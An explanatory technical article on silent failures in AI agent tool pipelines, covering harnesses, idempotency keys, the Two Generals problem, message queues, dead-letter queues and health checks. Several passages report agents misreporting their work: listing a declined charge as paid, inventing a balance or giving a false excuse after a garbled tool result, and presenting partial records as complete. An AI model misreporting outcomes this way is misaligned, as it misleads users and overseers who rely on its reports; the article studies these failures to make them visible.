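# Silent failures in AI agent tool pipelines, and designs that make them visible

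## How an agent's tool call can fail without anyone noticing

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until the task ends or something stops it. Each action is a tool call, a request to run a tool with particular inputs. A tool can be almost any software, such as a search engine, a customer database, an email account or a payment service.

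In a signalled failure, the tool's reply includes an explicit sign that the call failed, such as an error status. A silent failure produces no error signal that an observer can act on. For example, an agent might charge a customer twice, or search only a tenth of the records, and then report the job as done.

### The parts of the system

A language model on its own produces only text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." To call a tool, the model writes a structured request. Software called the harness then runs the call and shows the model the result.

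Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" as another name for the harness, but usage has not settled. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and "harness" for the layer that runs the loop. The harness in this second sense matters most for silent failures, because every result passes through it on the way to the model.

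An effect is a change a call makes in the world, such as a charge on a card, a message in an inbox, or a deleted file. An acknowledgement is a reply confirming that the service received a request or, in a stronger form, that it carried the request out. The overseer is the person or system responsible for noticing when the agent has gone wrong, such as a finance manager or a separate monitoring system.

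Each tool also has a contract that specifies its parameters, its possible errors, whether a repeated call is safe, and how to check the result. Some contracts cover much more than others. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built simulated services based on common industry conventions. The billing service accepts an optional idempotency key, an identifier that makes the service carry out a request at most once however often it arrives, and it provides an up-to-date list of charges. The mail service accepts no key, nobody can recall a sent message, and new messages take two minutes to appear in a search of the Sent folder. It is therefore harder for an agent to check whether an email was sent than whether a charge went through.

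Common standards also require little information from a tool's maker. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to language models, requires a tool definition to include a name and a machine-readable description of the inputs, called a schema. A description of the output is optional, as are annotations about the tool's behaviour, which the harness must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool can therefore comply fully with MCP without giving its callers any way to find out whether it worked.

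### One charge, step by step

Suppose a firm's agent has instructions to charge a customer $40 for an invoice and then email the finance team.

1. The model writes the request. It names the charging tool and fills in the customer, the invoice number and the amount. If the service counts in cents and the model writes 40, the customer pays forty cents. The schema asks for a whole number and 40 is a whole number, so no software objects, and neither the model nor the firm gets a warning. The rule about cents may well exist, but in a sentence of the tool's description. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, point out that no automatic check can enforce a rule that exists only as prose.

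2. The harness sends the request. Some harnesses retry by themselves after an error. The model then sees one call and one result, however many requests left the machine.

3. The service acts, if the request reaches it. A request that vanishes on the network leaves no trace in the service's records, so its operators have nothing to investigate. A request that arrives can still have several fates. The service may carry it out before answering or after the caller has stopped waiting, and it may do so only in part, more than once, or not at all, as Li sets out. The service's own records are the one place where these differ for certain.

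4. A reply comes back. It may mean "charged", or it may only mean "received", with the card network still to be asked. If no reply comes, the harness waits until a time limit passes and records a timeout, which looks the same whether the request or the reply went missing.

5. The model reads the result. It reads what the harness passes on, which can differ from what the service sent. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, a tool result must carry the identifier of the call it answers. The content is optional, and so is the flag that marks an error, and for most tools the developer's own code fills in both. A developer whose code catches an error and returns an empty result has hidden the failure from the model, since an empty result is also what a working tool returns when it has nothing to add.

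6. The agent writes its final report: "I charged the customer $40 and told finance." Anthropic separates the transcript, meaning everything the agent wrote and read during the task, from the outcome, meaning the final state of the world. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A final report is shorter still than the transcript, and a retry or a failed step can drop out of it.

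7. A person reads the report. By this point the firm's evidence for a $40 charge is one sentence. The finance manager could open the payment service's records and find the truth there, but a report of success gives no reason to look.

### Four ways for a failure to go unnoticed

In a fire-and-forget call, the sender does not wait for a reply or check for one. Notifications in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) work this way because the protocol forbids the receiver to respond. The rule comes from JSON-RPC 2.0, the message format underneath MCP. Its specification, as reprinted in GFI's software manuals, describes notifications as "not confirmable by definition", so the sender would not learn of any error.

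MCP tool calls are sent as requests, which get a response, so an agent is more likely to encounter fire-and-forget messaging, where the sender doesn't wait for a result, inside the tool. For example, a firm's email tool might hand a message for the finance team to a mail program and return "ok" without waiting. If the mail program then rejects the address, the model has already read "ok" and the finance team never gets the email.

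When a request or reply is lost, the agent does see that something went wrong. If the call to the payment service times out, however, the agent cannot tell whether the charge exists, so the action has an unknown outcome. If the agent sends the request again and the first one had gone through, the customer pays $80, while the second reply correctly confirms a $40 charge without mentioning the other one. If the agent gives up, the invoice may stay unpaid. The agent can often find out what happened with a read-back, a query made after an action to check whether its effect exists, provided that the tool offers one and its answer is up to date.

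A reply can also arrive promptly with a success status, which is code 200 for web services, and still be wrong. Li and colleagues describe a commercial people-search service that uses the abbreviation "vp" for vice presidents. A caller who writes "vice_president" gets status 200 and an empty list, as if no such people existed. The same service ignores a company-size filter in the wrong format and returns people from companies of every size. This second failure is harder to notice, because an empty list might make a careful reader suspicious, but a long list of plausible names looks normal.

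In the fourth case, the software around the model works correctly, but the agent reports the failure as a success. For example, the payment service returns an error because the bank declined the card, the harness passes the error on with its flag set, and the agent's final report lists the invoice as paid.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failure that an agent can misreport in several ways. A user asks for an account balance, and the tool returns the status "ok" with a string of garbage where the number should be. An honest agent would tell the user that the account service returned an unreadable value. An agent may instead invent a balance or repeat the garbage as if it were one. It may also decline with a false excuse, such as having no access to account balances, even though the tool provides that access. The false excuse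 hides the failure just as well as a made-up number does, because the user concludes that the agent lacks a feature and nobody repairs the account service.

### Silent to whom

Researchers define silent failure slightly differently. Sethi and colleagues call a failure signalled if the reply's status reports it, and unsignalled if the reply keeps a success-like status when its content is missing or unusable. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent failure as a reply with a success status whose content does not answer the request. Its example is a catalogue service that ignores one misnamed filter and counts too many samples.

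The garbage balance and the inflated count both carry a success status, but the inflated count is harder to catch. Anyone who reads the garbage can tell that it isn't a balance, while the only way to find out that the count is wrong is to query the service further.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, bring the observer into the definition. They count a failure as silent when the call appears successful, the information that comes back is not good enough for the task, and nobody adequately discloses the shortfall to the user or agent downstream. The last condition matters because the same event can be plain in one place and invisible in another. The $40 charge shows how far the views can diverge, if the harness passes timeouts and errors on to the model:

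| What happened | Payment service's records | Harness's log | What the model reads | What the person may read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | Nothing | A timeout | A timeout | Depends on the agent |
| The charge went through, but the reply got lost | One charge | A timeout | A timeout | Depends on the agent |
| The harness retried by itself, and both requests went through | Two charges | Two requests | One success | "Charged $40" |
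| The bank declined the card, and the agent misreported it | A declined attempt | An error | An error | "Charged $40" |

In the third row, the agent's report matches everything the model read. A better or more honest model would have written the same sentence, so the fix has to be made in the harness or the payment service. In the fourth row, the model's input contained the facts, and someone who compared the harness's log with the final report would quickly catch the error.

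Some errors are kept from the model by design. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides errors into two kinds. Tool execution errors include a date in the wrong format or a failure in the service behind the tool, and harnesses should show these to the model so that it can correct itself. Protocol errors concern the structure of the request. The model is less likely to be able to fix these, and harnesses may pass them on but don't have to. *Errors*, from the documentation for MCP's TypeScript software kit, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees" and advises developers to "pick by audience". This is sensible engineering, but it means an error can be fully reported to the harness without reaching the model.

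An error can also reach the model but not the developer's code. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. According to Anthropic, when one of these tools fails, the model deals with the error and tries to offer an alternative answer or an explanation, and the developer's code does not have to handle it. A developer who counts only the errors that reach that code will miss these failures.

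Cloud engineers call a related problem gray failure, a fault subtle enough that some parts of a system detect it and others do not (Huang, Guo and colleagues, *Gray Failure*).

Whatever monitors an agent can also miss failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an account of one agent system in daily use, describes incidents in which automated tests kept passing while a person who looked at the product as a user would noticed that something was wrong. Having a second language model do the checking does not solve the problem, because that model can also fail silently.

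### Why agents raise the stakes

Lost replies and misleading success codes affect ordinary programs too, but a conventional billing program follows fixed branches. If a reply lacks a charge number, the program either stops or continues in the same way every time, and a tester can find out which. An agent chooses its next step based on the text it has, and it can continue from almost any text. This flexibility may lead it to check an odd reply with a read-back that no programmer planned, but it also removes the crash that would have alerted someone to the failure.

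If a tool returns "ok" for a charge that never happened, the agent may go on to mark the invoice as paid, cancel the reminder to the customer and tell finance that the money is on its way. Each of these later calls works correctly. Anthropic notes that mistakes in such many-step tasks "can propagate and compound". In this case, the later records also make the charge appear to have gone through, since a manager who checks the invoice system will find the invoice marked as paid.

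A claim can also become broader as it passes from a tool to the reader, which Singh and colleagues call silent amplification. In their example, a page limit makes a service return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents these to the reader as "the records", falsely implying that the set is complete.

When conventional software fails, its report usually shows a blank field or an error code where the number should be. An agent can write just as confidently about a charge that doesn't exist as about one that does, so readers can't tell the two apart by the style of the report. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that people or downstream systems can recover from a loud, honest failure, such as a statement that the data is unavailable, but not from a silent fabrication. That is a little too strong for the $40 charge, because the customer's bank statement will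 eventually reveal the error. By then, though, the firm has acted on the report for weeks, and it learns of the error from the customer.

A person who approves each tool call can still miss a failure, because approval comes before the call. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the harness show the inputs before sending them. A finance manager who clicks "allow" on a $40 charge learns what the agent is about to attempt, but must still rely on the agent's report of what happened afterwards.

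## Theory: what a caller can know when no reply arrives

An agent that requests a $40 charge and gets no reply doesn't know whether the charge went through, but it still has to decide whether to send the request again. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and some of the limits they found apply no matter how capable the agent is.

### The Two Generals problem

Jim Gray, a database researcher, described the best-known version in 1978, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells it. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If they attack together, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may never arrive. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other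 will too.

Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A won't attack without it, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on. The generals never reach a point where both can attack, even if every message arrives.

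The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. If there are none, B has never heard of the plan, so zero messages are too few. Assume that k messages are too few, and suppose that k + 1 would be enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Because the generals only attack together, the other general must attack too, even if the message is lost. The last message therefore makes no difference, so k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

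Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of knowledge. Each delivered message adds at most one layer of knowledge. First B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, then B knows that A knows that B knows it. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which has infinitely many of these layers, and no finite number of messages can supply that. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that if generals who hear nothing stay in camp, then under any correct protocol neither general ever attacks.

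Randomness helps a little. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study a method in which one general rolls a die with one side per round of messages and includes the result in every message. Each general tracks the level of confirmation reached, and they disagree only if the die matches one particular level. With R rounds, the risk of a lone attack is at most 1 in R if the enemy can't see the die when choosing which messages to stop. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can do better in the worst case, so a hundred rounds still leave a risk of 1%.

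A charge is easier than a joint attack because the payment service can take the money when the request arrives, without first being sure of anything about the agent. The agent then needs to receive only one reply to learn what happened. But whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived. If that message was the agent's request, the agent can't tell whether the charge exists. A service that replied last has to be ready for the same request again, because it can't tell whether the agent received the reply.

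### What an acknowledgement covers

Even when a reply arrives, it may come from a part of the system that can't check the result. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made what is known as the end-to-end argument, that many guarantees can only come from the applications at the two ends of a connection because only they have the information to check the result.

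One of their examples is the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned a receipt whenever it delivered a message to the target computer. The receipts helped control congestion but were of little use to applications, because a computer can receive a message and crash before acting on it. The sender needs a reply from the target application itself, saying either "I did it" or "I didn't".

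"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. A disk can misread the file, software can garble it, memory can fail, the network can lose or repeat a packet, and either computer can crash halfway through. A perfect network would remove only one of these threats. The paper recommends a form of read-back, in which the receiving program reads the copy from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short number that almost always changes if the data does) and sends it back. Comparing it with the original file's checksum catches damage wherever it happened.

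A network at MIT lacked such a check. It only verified packets on each hop between gateways, but programmers assumed that this made their transfers reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

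For the $40 charge, an "ok" from a web server in front of the payment system confirms only that the request arrived, like the ARPANET's receipt. Saltzer and colleagues note that confirmation of receipt can be as good as confirmation of completion if the receiver takes responsibility for finishing whatever it accepts. That may not be enough if the receiver can refuse the action, as a bank can when it declines a card.

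"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" presents its argument as a guideline, and identifying the ends takes some care. The finance manager wants to know whether the money moved, so the ends are the manager and the payment service's records. The agent sits between them, so its final report is only an intermediate acknowledgement.

### Delivery guarantees and exactly-once effects

Under at-most-once delivery, a request arrives once or not at all. A sender that never repeats a request gets this guarantee if the network doesn't duplicate messages, but some charges will never happen. Under at-least-once delivery, the sender repeats the request until it gets an acknowledgement, so some charges may happen twice. The firm wants an exactly-once effect, meaning one charge however many copies of the request arrive.

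Even a perfect exactly-once message queue wouldn't guarantee this, as Brooker (2014) points out. For example, a program could take a task from the queue, charge the card and crash before recording that it had finished. The program that takes over the task then can't tell whether to charge again. Brooker suspects that no general solution exists for all side effects. The simplest practical remedy is to make the task idempotent, so that repeating it doesn't change the result. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but charging $40 isn't, because each repeat takes another $40.

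### A model of what the caller can see

Li formalises the problem for agents. A request has one of five hidden outcomes, and in Li's simulated services the caller's view of them overlaps:

| Outcome | What happened | What the caller first sees |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The service never carried out the request | A timeout or server error |
| Committed | The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | A timeout or server error |
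| Late | The request is still on its way and will take effect later | A timeout |
| Partial | Only the first half of a batch took effect | A timeout |
| Duplicated | The network delivered the request twice, and both copies took effect | A success |

The caller can then read the state back, but the result may be out of date. Li calls this read lag λ, so a read at time t shows only effects from before t − λ.

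Two outcomes are observation-equivalent for a given response if they are equally likely to produce it, and if every read returns the same result under both until the request's effect becomes visible. After a timeout, the absent, committed and late outcomes are observation-equivalent. An up-to-date list of charges immediately shows a committed charge, but it can't distinguish an absent charge from a late one until the late one appears.

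*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design for agents that write to databases. In this design, an unknown outcome is a state of the client, not of the database, and the client resolves it by retrying or querying under the same identifier.

### Why checking is not enough

Suppose the payment service accepts no idempotency key and its list of charges is always up to date. The agent's request gets held up and takes effect 90 seconds after it was sent, a delay Li uses in some of the tests.

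- **0 seconds:** The harness sends the $40 charge.
- **30 seconds:** The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout.
- **35 seconds:** The agent reads the list of charges and finds nothing.
- **40 seconds:** The agent sends the charge again, and the service confirms it.
- **45 seconds:** The agent reads the list again, finds exactly one charge and reports the invoice as paid.
- **90 seconds:** The original request takes effect, and the customer has now paid $80.

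The agent checked both before and after the retry, and its report was true at the time. The same thing happened in one of Li's recorded runs. An agent using the model Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post, got a timeout, looked for the post, published it again, checked the list and reported that it had finished. The original post then appeared at 90 seconds.

Li's Proposition 1 shows that a better schedule of checks can't guarantee a single charge. Let t₀ be the time of the timeout, and compare a world where the original request never takes effect with one where it takes effect at t₀ + δ. Suppose a policy acts only on what the caller observes and always completes the task within time T when the request is lost. If δ is greater than T + λ, any such policy is certain to produce a duplicate when the request is late.

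The proof has three steps:

1. If the original is lost, the only way to complete the task is to send the request again, so the policy does this by t₀ + T.
2. If the original is late, no read can reveal it before t₀ + δ + λ. Up to the moment of the retry, the caller therefore sees the same things in both worlds, and it retries in both.
3. The late original then takes effect at t₀ + δ, in addition to the retry.

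In the timeline, δ is 60 seconds, T is 10 seconds and λ is zero. The condition is stricter than necessary for the proof, because the two worlds look the same whenever T is less than δ + λ. A read lag therefore makes duplicates more likely. If an email goes out five seconds after the timeout and the Sent folder lags by two minutes, an agent that checks after one minute will find nothing and send the email again.

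The proposition applies only to writes that aren't idempotent and don't accept a key, and only when the caller can't rely on any limit on the delay. It also assumes that the policy always completes the task, so an agent can still avoid the duplicate by stopping and reporting the charge as uncertain. A service that let the agent cancel the original request before sending another would also avoid the problem, but Li's model has no such operation.

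### How a reused key solves the problem

A network can discard duplicate packets that it created by retransmitting. But Saltzer and colleagues noted that when an application gives up waiting and sends its request again, the network treats the two as different messages. The application has to mark them as the same request, which it can do with an idempotency key.

According to *Idempotent requests*, in the payment company Stripe's developer documentation, the caller generates a unique string, called a key, and sends it with the request. Once the operation begins, Stripe saves the result under that key. If another request arrives with the same key and details, Stripe returns the saved result instead of charging again. If the details differ, it returns an error.

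A key prevents the delayed request from charging the customer twice. The agent sends the original with a key at 0 seconds, gets a timeout at 30 and sends the request again with the same key at 35, without needing to check anything first. The service makes the charge and confirms it. When the original arrives at 90 seconds, the service finds that it has already handled a request with that key and doesn't charge the card again, so the customer pays only $40.

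Li's Proposition 2 generalises this. If a service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped, then resending with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives produces exactly one effect in all five cases. The shared key ensures that at most one copy takes effect, and resending until an acknowledgement arrives ensures that at least one does.

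This works only if the first attempt includes the key, since a key added on the retry has nothing to match. A key sent from the start also protects against the network delivering the request twice. Checking helps little in that case, because the caller receives an ordinary success response and both charges may already exist.

Real services meet these conditions only in part. In version 1 of its API, Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. Once a key is deleted, a request that reuses it can cause a new charge. Safe retries therefore still depend on a limit on delay, because the service has to keep each key for longer than the slowest request can take. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells callers to stop retrying after 24 hours and use the records to work out what happened.

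The saved result can also be an error. If the first attempt returns status 500, a general server error, the charge may or may not exist, and retrying with the same key returns the same 500. An agent that kept resending until it got a success could continue for a day without learning whether the charge exists. Version 2 of the API is closer to Li's conditions, because it handles a retry by trying to complete the work that failed or partly failed.

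Stripe suggests using either a random string or one derived from an object such as a shopping cart as the idempotency key. An agent can reconstruct a key derived from the invoice number after a restart. But if a customer owes two $40 instalments on one invoice and the agent sends both on the same day, the second request returns the first one's result and the customer isn't charged again. Stripe marks such replies with a header, but if the harness drops it, the agent sees what looks like a second successful charge.

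### Waiting for a known limit

A reliable limit on the delay also solves the problem. Suppose the service guarantees that a request takes effect within 120 seconds of being sent or not at all. After the timeout, the agent waits until 120 seconds after sending the request and then reads the list. The original request took effect at 90 seconds, so the agent finds one charge and stops. If the list were empty, the agent could safely send another request.

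If the read-back lags, the agent must also wait for the lag to pass. With the same guarantee, an agent checking for an email in a Sent folder that is two minutes behind would have to wait four minutes. Li notes that few services publish such a limit, and none of the simulated ones do.

Guessing a limit is less safe, because some requests may take longer than the guess. When Li drew delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, 18% exceeded an hour.

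### What theory cannot show

These proofs show what can happen, but not how often. The Two Generals result applies even to a channel that loses one message in a billion. Proposition 1 depends on a request taking effect after the agent has retried, which might never happen with a service whose requests always finish or fail within a second.

The proofs also don't predict whether an agent will respond to a timeout by retrying without checking, reading the list first, giving up or asking a person. Only experiments can measure this. Li found that leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated 0.5% of writes when the reply to a timed-out request was lost, but 56% when the request was still on its way.

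## Engineering practice: acknowledgements, dead-letter queues and health checks

Engineers who run large online services have standard ways of handling lost and late messages. Many of these involve a message queue, which stores messages from one program until another is ready to process them. The program that sends a message is the publisher, the one that processes it is the consumer, and the software that runs the queue is the broker. When the firm's agent emails finance about the $40 charge, its email tool might publish the message to a queue, and a mail program might pick it up a minute later. By then the tool has returned its result and the agent has gone on to its next step.

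### Acknowledgements on both sides of a queue

A message can be lost on its way into or out of the queue, so each step has its own acknowledgement. *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms*, from the documentation for the widely used broker RabbitMQ, describes both.

With publisher confirms, the broker sends the publisher a confirm for each message. Both sides number the messages from 1, so the publisher can tell which ones the broker has handled. If a message has to survive a restart, the broker saves it to disk before confirming it. Once the broker confirms a message, it is responsible for it (Vanlightly, 2017, *RabbitMQ vs Kafka Part 4*). If the broker can't handle a message, it sends a negative acknowledgement, and the publisher remains responsible for the message and can try again. Without confirms, publishing is fire-and-forget, and messages can easily get lost.

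The simplest way to use confirms is to wait for each one before sending the next message. In an example from RabbitMQ's *Reliable Publishing with Publisher Confirms*, the publisher waits up to five seconds and treats a missing confirm as an error. Waiting slows publishing considerably, and if a confirm is missing, the publisher still doesn't know whether the broker accepted the message.

In RabbitMQ, the consumer acknowledges each message after processing it, and the broker then deletes its copy. If the consumer's connection closes first, the broker puts the message back in the queue and delivers it again, flagged as a redelivery. Amazon's queue service, SQS, instead hides a message for a set time while a consumer works on it, and makes it available again if the consumer hasn't deleted it by then. In both systems, the consumer may already have done the work before the message is redelivered,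 so RabbitMQ's documentation tells developers to make consumers idempotent.

A consumer can also choose automatic acknowledgement, in which the broker immediately counts each message it sends as delivered. If the connection then drops, the message is lost. RabbitMQ's documentation describes this mode as unsafe, though it is faster.

The two acknowledgements are independent, so a publisher's confirm doesn't cover anything the consumer does. RabbitMQ even confirms a message whose address matches no queue. If the publisher marked the message as mandatory, RabbitMQ returns it before confirming it. Otherwise, the publisher gets no indication that the message never entered a queue.

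When a tool result is based on a publisher confirm, it tells the agent at best that the email is in the queue, not that the finance team has received it. The mail program sends its acknowledgement to the broker, so the agent never sees it. A developer who wants the agent to know about delivery has to add another way to report it, such as a status that the agent can look up by message number.

The agent can also be the consumer, with each message in the queue describing a task. If the harness acknowledges the message on receipt, a crash loses the task. If it waits until the agent finishes, a crash makes the broker give the whole task to a new run, which may charge a card that the first run already charged. These duplicates are harder to catch than those from an ordinary program, because the second run may word an email differently or split the work into different calls, so a service that looks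 for identical requests can miss them.

### Dead-letter queues

Some messages fail every time, such as an invoice file so badly damaged that it crashes any program that opens it. Engineers call such a message a poison pill, a term that AWS's *Capturing problematic messages in Amazon SQS* also uses. With automatic redelivery it would circulate indefinitely, taking up bandwidth and processing power. A dead-letter queue gets it out of the way. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* describes how this works in Amazon's service:

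1. The operator sets a retry limit, the number of times that consumers may receive a message. With a limit of 1, a single failure is enough, so AWS advises setting it high enough for some retries.
2. When a message exceeds the limit, SQS moves it to the dead-letter queue.
3. An alarm tells the operator that a message has arrived there, provided that someone has set one up.
4. The operator examines the message and the logs, fixes the cause and replays the message. By default, the replay moves it back to its original queue, and AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS* explains how to set the speed.

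Each stage depends on a decision someone has to make in advance. AWS notes on its engineering blog that SQS doesn't create dead-letter queues automatically. RabbitMQ discards a message that a consumer permanently rejects unless someone has configured a place to send it.

Messages in a dead-letter queue also expire. For standard queues, SQS counts a message's age from when it first entered the original queue, even after it moves. If a message spends one day in the original queue and the dead-letter queue keeps messages for four days, SQS deletes it after three days in the dead-letter queue. Without an alarm, a message that fails before a long weekend may be deleted before anyone sees it.

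The agent equivalent of a dead-letter queue is a list of the calls and tasks that the harness abandoned, with their inputs and errors, and a person assigned to read it. Without such a list, a call that failed five times is recorded only in a few lines of a transcript.

Replaying a message can also cause the duplicate that the earlier retries avoided. Suppose a charge goes through on Friday, but the consumer crashes each time before acknowledging the message, which ends up in the dead-letter queue. If the idempotency key that made Friday's retries safe has expired by the time an engineer replays the message on Monday, the charge goes through again.

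Dead-letter queues also miss failures that the consumer reports as successes, and this weakness matters more for agents than for other software. An ordinary program that can't read a damaged invoice crashes, and the message goes back to the queue. An agent given the same invoice may write a plausible summary and finish normally, so the harness acknowledges the task and the message never reaches the retry limit that would send it to the dead-letter queue.

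### The transactional outbox

*Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), originally an internal Amazon memo by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, starts with the common problem of sending a message to a service that might be down. The problem is harder when the sender also has to update its own database. Suppose a billing program has to mark an invoice as paid and publish a receipt for the customer. If it updates the database first and then crashes, the customer gets no receipt. If it publishes first and then crashes, the customer has a receipt for an invoice still recorded as unpaid. A restarted program can't repair either case if it has no record of what it was about to do.

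The transactional outbox is a common solution. It relies on database transactions, in which either all of the changes take effect or none do.

1. In a single transaction, the program marks the invoice as paid and adds the receipt to a table called the outbox.
2. A separate program, the relay, reads the unsent rows, publishes each one to the queue and waits for the broker's confirm.
3. The relay marks the row as sent.

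If the relay crashes between the second and third steps, it publishes the receipt again when it restarts. The outbox therefore provides at-least-once delivery, so consumers still have to handle duplicates. Operators can also monitor the age of the oldest unsent row. If it is an hour old, the relay has probably stopped.

A harness can use the same idea by saving each intended call and its idempotency key in the transaction that saves the agent's progress. After a crash, the rows without a result are the calls whose outcome is unknown. The harness can look each one up or resend it with its original key, instead of relying on a transcript that may end before the call. But the transaction covers only the firm's own database. If an outbox row shows that the agent meant to charge a customer, the harness still needs a reply or a read-back from the payment service to determine whether the charge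 went through.

### Health checks and heartbeats

Health checks test whether a whole component works, while acknowledgements track single messages. Operators often run health checks from a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over many servers and stops using those that fail the check. Haken's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes two main kinds. In a shallow check, the server tests only itself, for example by checking that its main processes are running. In a deep check, it also tests the services it depends on, such as a database.

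Haken uses the example of a network fault that makes a fifth of the database queries from one group of servers time out. Every server passes a shallow check, even though customers may be getting errors. In a deep check, the server sends the database a query, gets no answer and reports a failure. After enough failures in a row, the load balancer sends customers to other servers. In one AWS demonstration, the servers answer shallow checks by simply returning a success reply, so they all still count as healthy after the table they read from has gone missing.

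Deep checks can also cause damage. If the system automatically replaces servers that fail them, a brief database problem can make it replace every server at once, and Haken advises against combining deep checks with automatic replacement. The software company Cloudsoft describes a case in *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer*. An overloaded database became so slow that the deep checks timed out, and the load balancer took the servers out of use. With no traffic, the database recovered, the checks passed and the cycle began again. The site was down for only a few minutes each time, and the firm's alarm was set to go off after 15 minutes of downtime, so nobody got an alert.

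A heartbeat is a regular signal that a component sends while it is working, and a watcher raises an alarm when the signal stops. In Haken's design, each server writes its status and the time to a shared table. A watcher reads the table every minute and marks a server as unhealthy if it has written nothing for five minutes. Because the watcher could itself be faulty, Haken suggests letting it shut down only one server a minute, and alerting a person if it tries to do more.

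Heartbeats are well suited to detecting silent failures because the alarm doesn't depend on an error message. However, they only work if the process checking for them is running. In the agent system described in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a monitoring script was dead for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

In an agent's tool pipeline, a tool server passes a shallow check if it responds when the harness connects. A deep check of the email tool would send a message to a test mailbox and confirm that it arrived. A deep check of the charging tool would make a real charge and refund it, which few firms would want to do every minute.

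It is safer to base an alarm on an agent's effects than on its reports. A billing agent's heartbeat could be the daily report that finance expects by eight in the morning, with an alarm if it doesn't come, but the agent can deliver that report on time without having charged anyone. The alarm could instead alert finance when the payment service shows no new charges on a day with invoices due.

### Gray failure

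Redundant servers help only if the system detects that one of them needs replacing, which it doesn't do in a gray failure. Huang and colleagues argue that the key feature of these failures is differential observability, meaning that a problem affects an application but the system's failure detectors may not pick it up. Examples in muratbuffalo's *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) include slow performance, random packet loss, unreliable disks and memory leaks. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that passes every test run from inside its data centre, while its users have spent the last hour trying to get requests through an overwhelmed firewall.

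The people-search service that returned an empty list for "vice_president" fits this description. A monitor that checks for status 200 would miss the fault, and so would one that sends the same valid query every time. The agent is the application here, and it may be the only part of the system that receives the bad result.

An agent can also hide a gray failure from its operators by working around it. If a tool fails on every third call and the agent retries, the tasks still succeed and nobody repairs the tool. Amazon's engineers guard against this in ordinary software. According to AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, they track how often their services retry and set alarms for when retries become frequent. A harness could count retries and empty results for each tool in the same way.

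### When nobody acts on the signal

The signals these mechanisms produce are useful only if someone or something responds to them correctly. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used data systems, including the databases Cassandra and Redis. It classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

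In 44 of these 48 cases (92%), the software detected a non-fatal error and signalled it explicitly, but the error-handling code handled it incorrectly. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, that code ignored the error or only logged it. For example, the database HBase splits a table when it grows too large. In one failure, HBase removed its record of the old table section, failed to create the new ones, logged "split failed" and carried on, losing the data. In another case, the handler contained a log message and a "TODO" comment where the clean-up code should have been. A user with a 4,000-machine cluster reported having to log in to every machine to stop the leftover processes.

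The developers had logged all but one of the ignored errors, but the right line was hard to find. When Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the failures with as little activity as possible, the median failure still produced 824 log messages.

Yuan and colleagues point out that errors that software handles correctly don't lead to failure reports, so their study couldn't count them. The 92% therefore doesn't mean that error-handling code usually fails. The study also leaves out failures that no user noticed, which makes it better evidence about ignored signals than about failures with no signal.

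Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that searches code for three simple mistakes, including empty error handlers. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice in nine systems, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of these. The code that connects a tool to an agent is full of error handlers, so a similar search could find ones that turn an error into an empty result.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a queue for undeliverable orders, but its medical staff didn't know it existed. The queue was part of a new electronic health record made by Oracle Cerner, which went live at a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), a doctor placing an order had to choose a location from a menu that included locations that didn't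 match the order. If the doctor picked one of these, the system treated the order as successful and sent it to the "unknown queue", where no clinic would see it.

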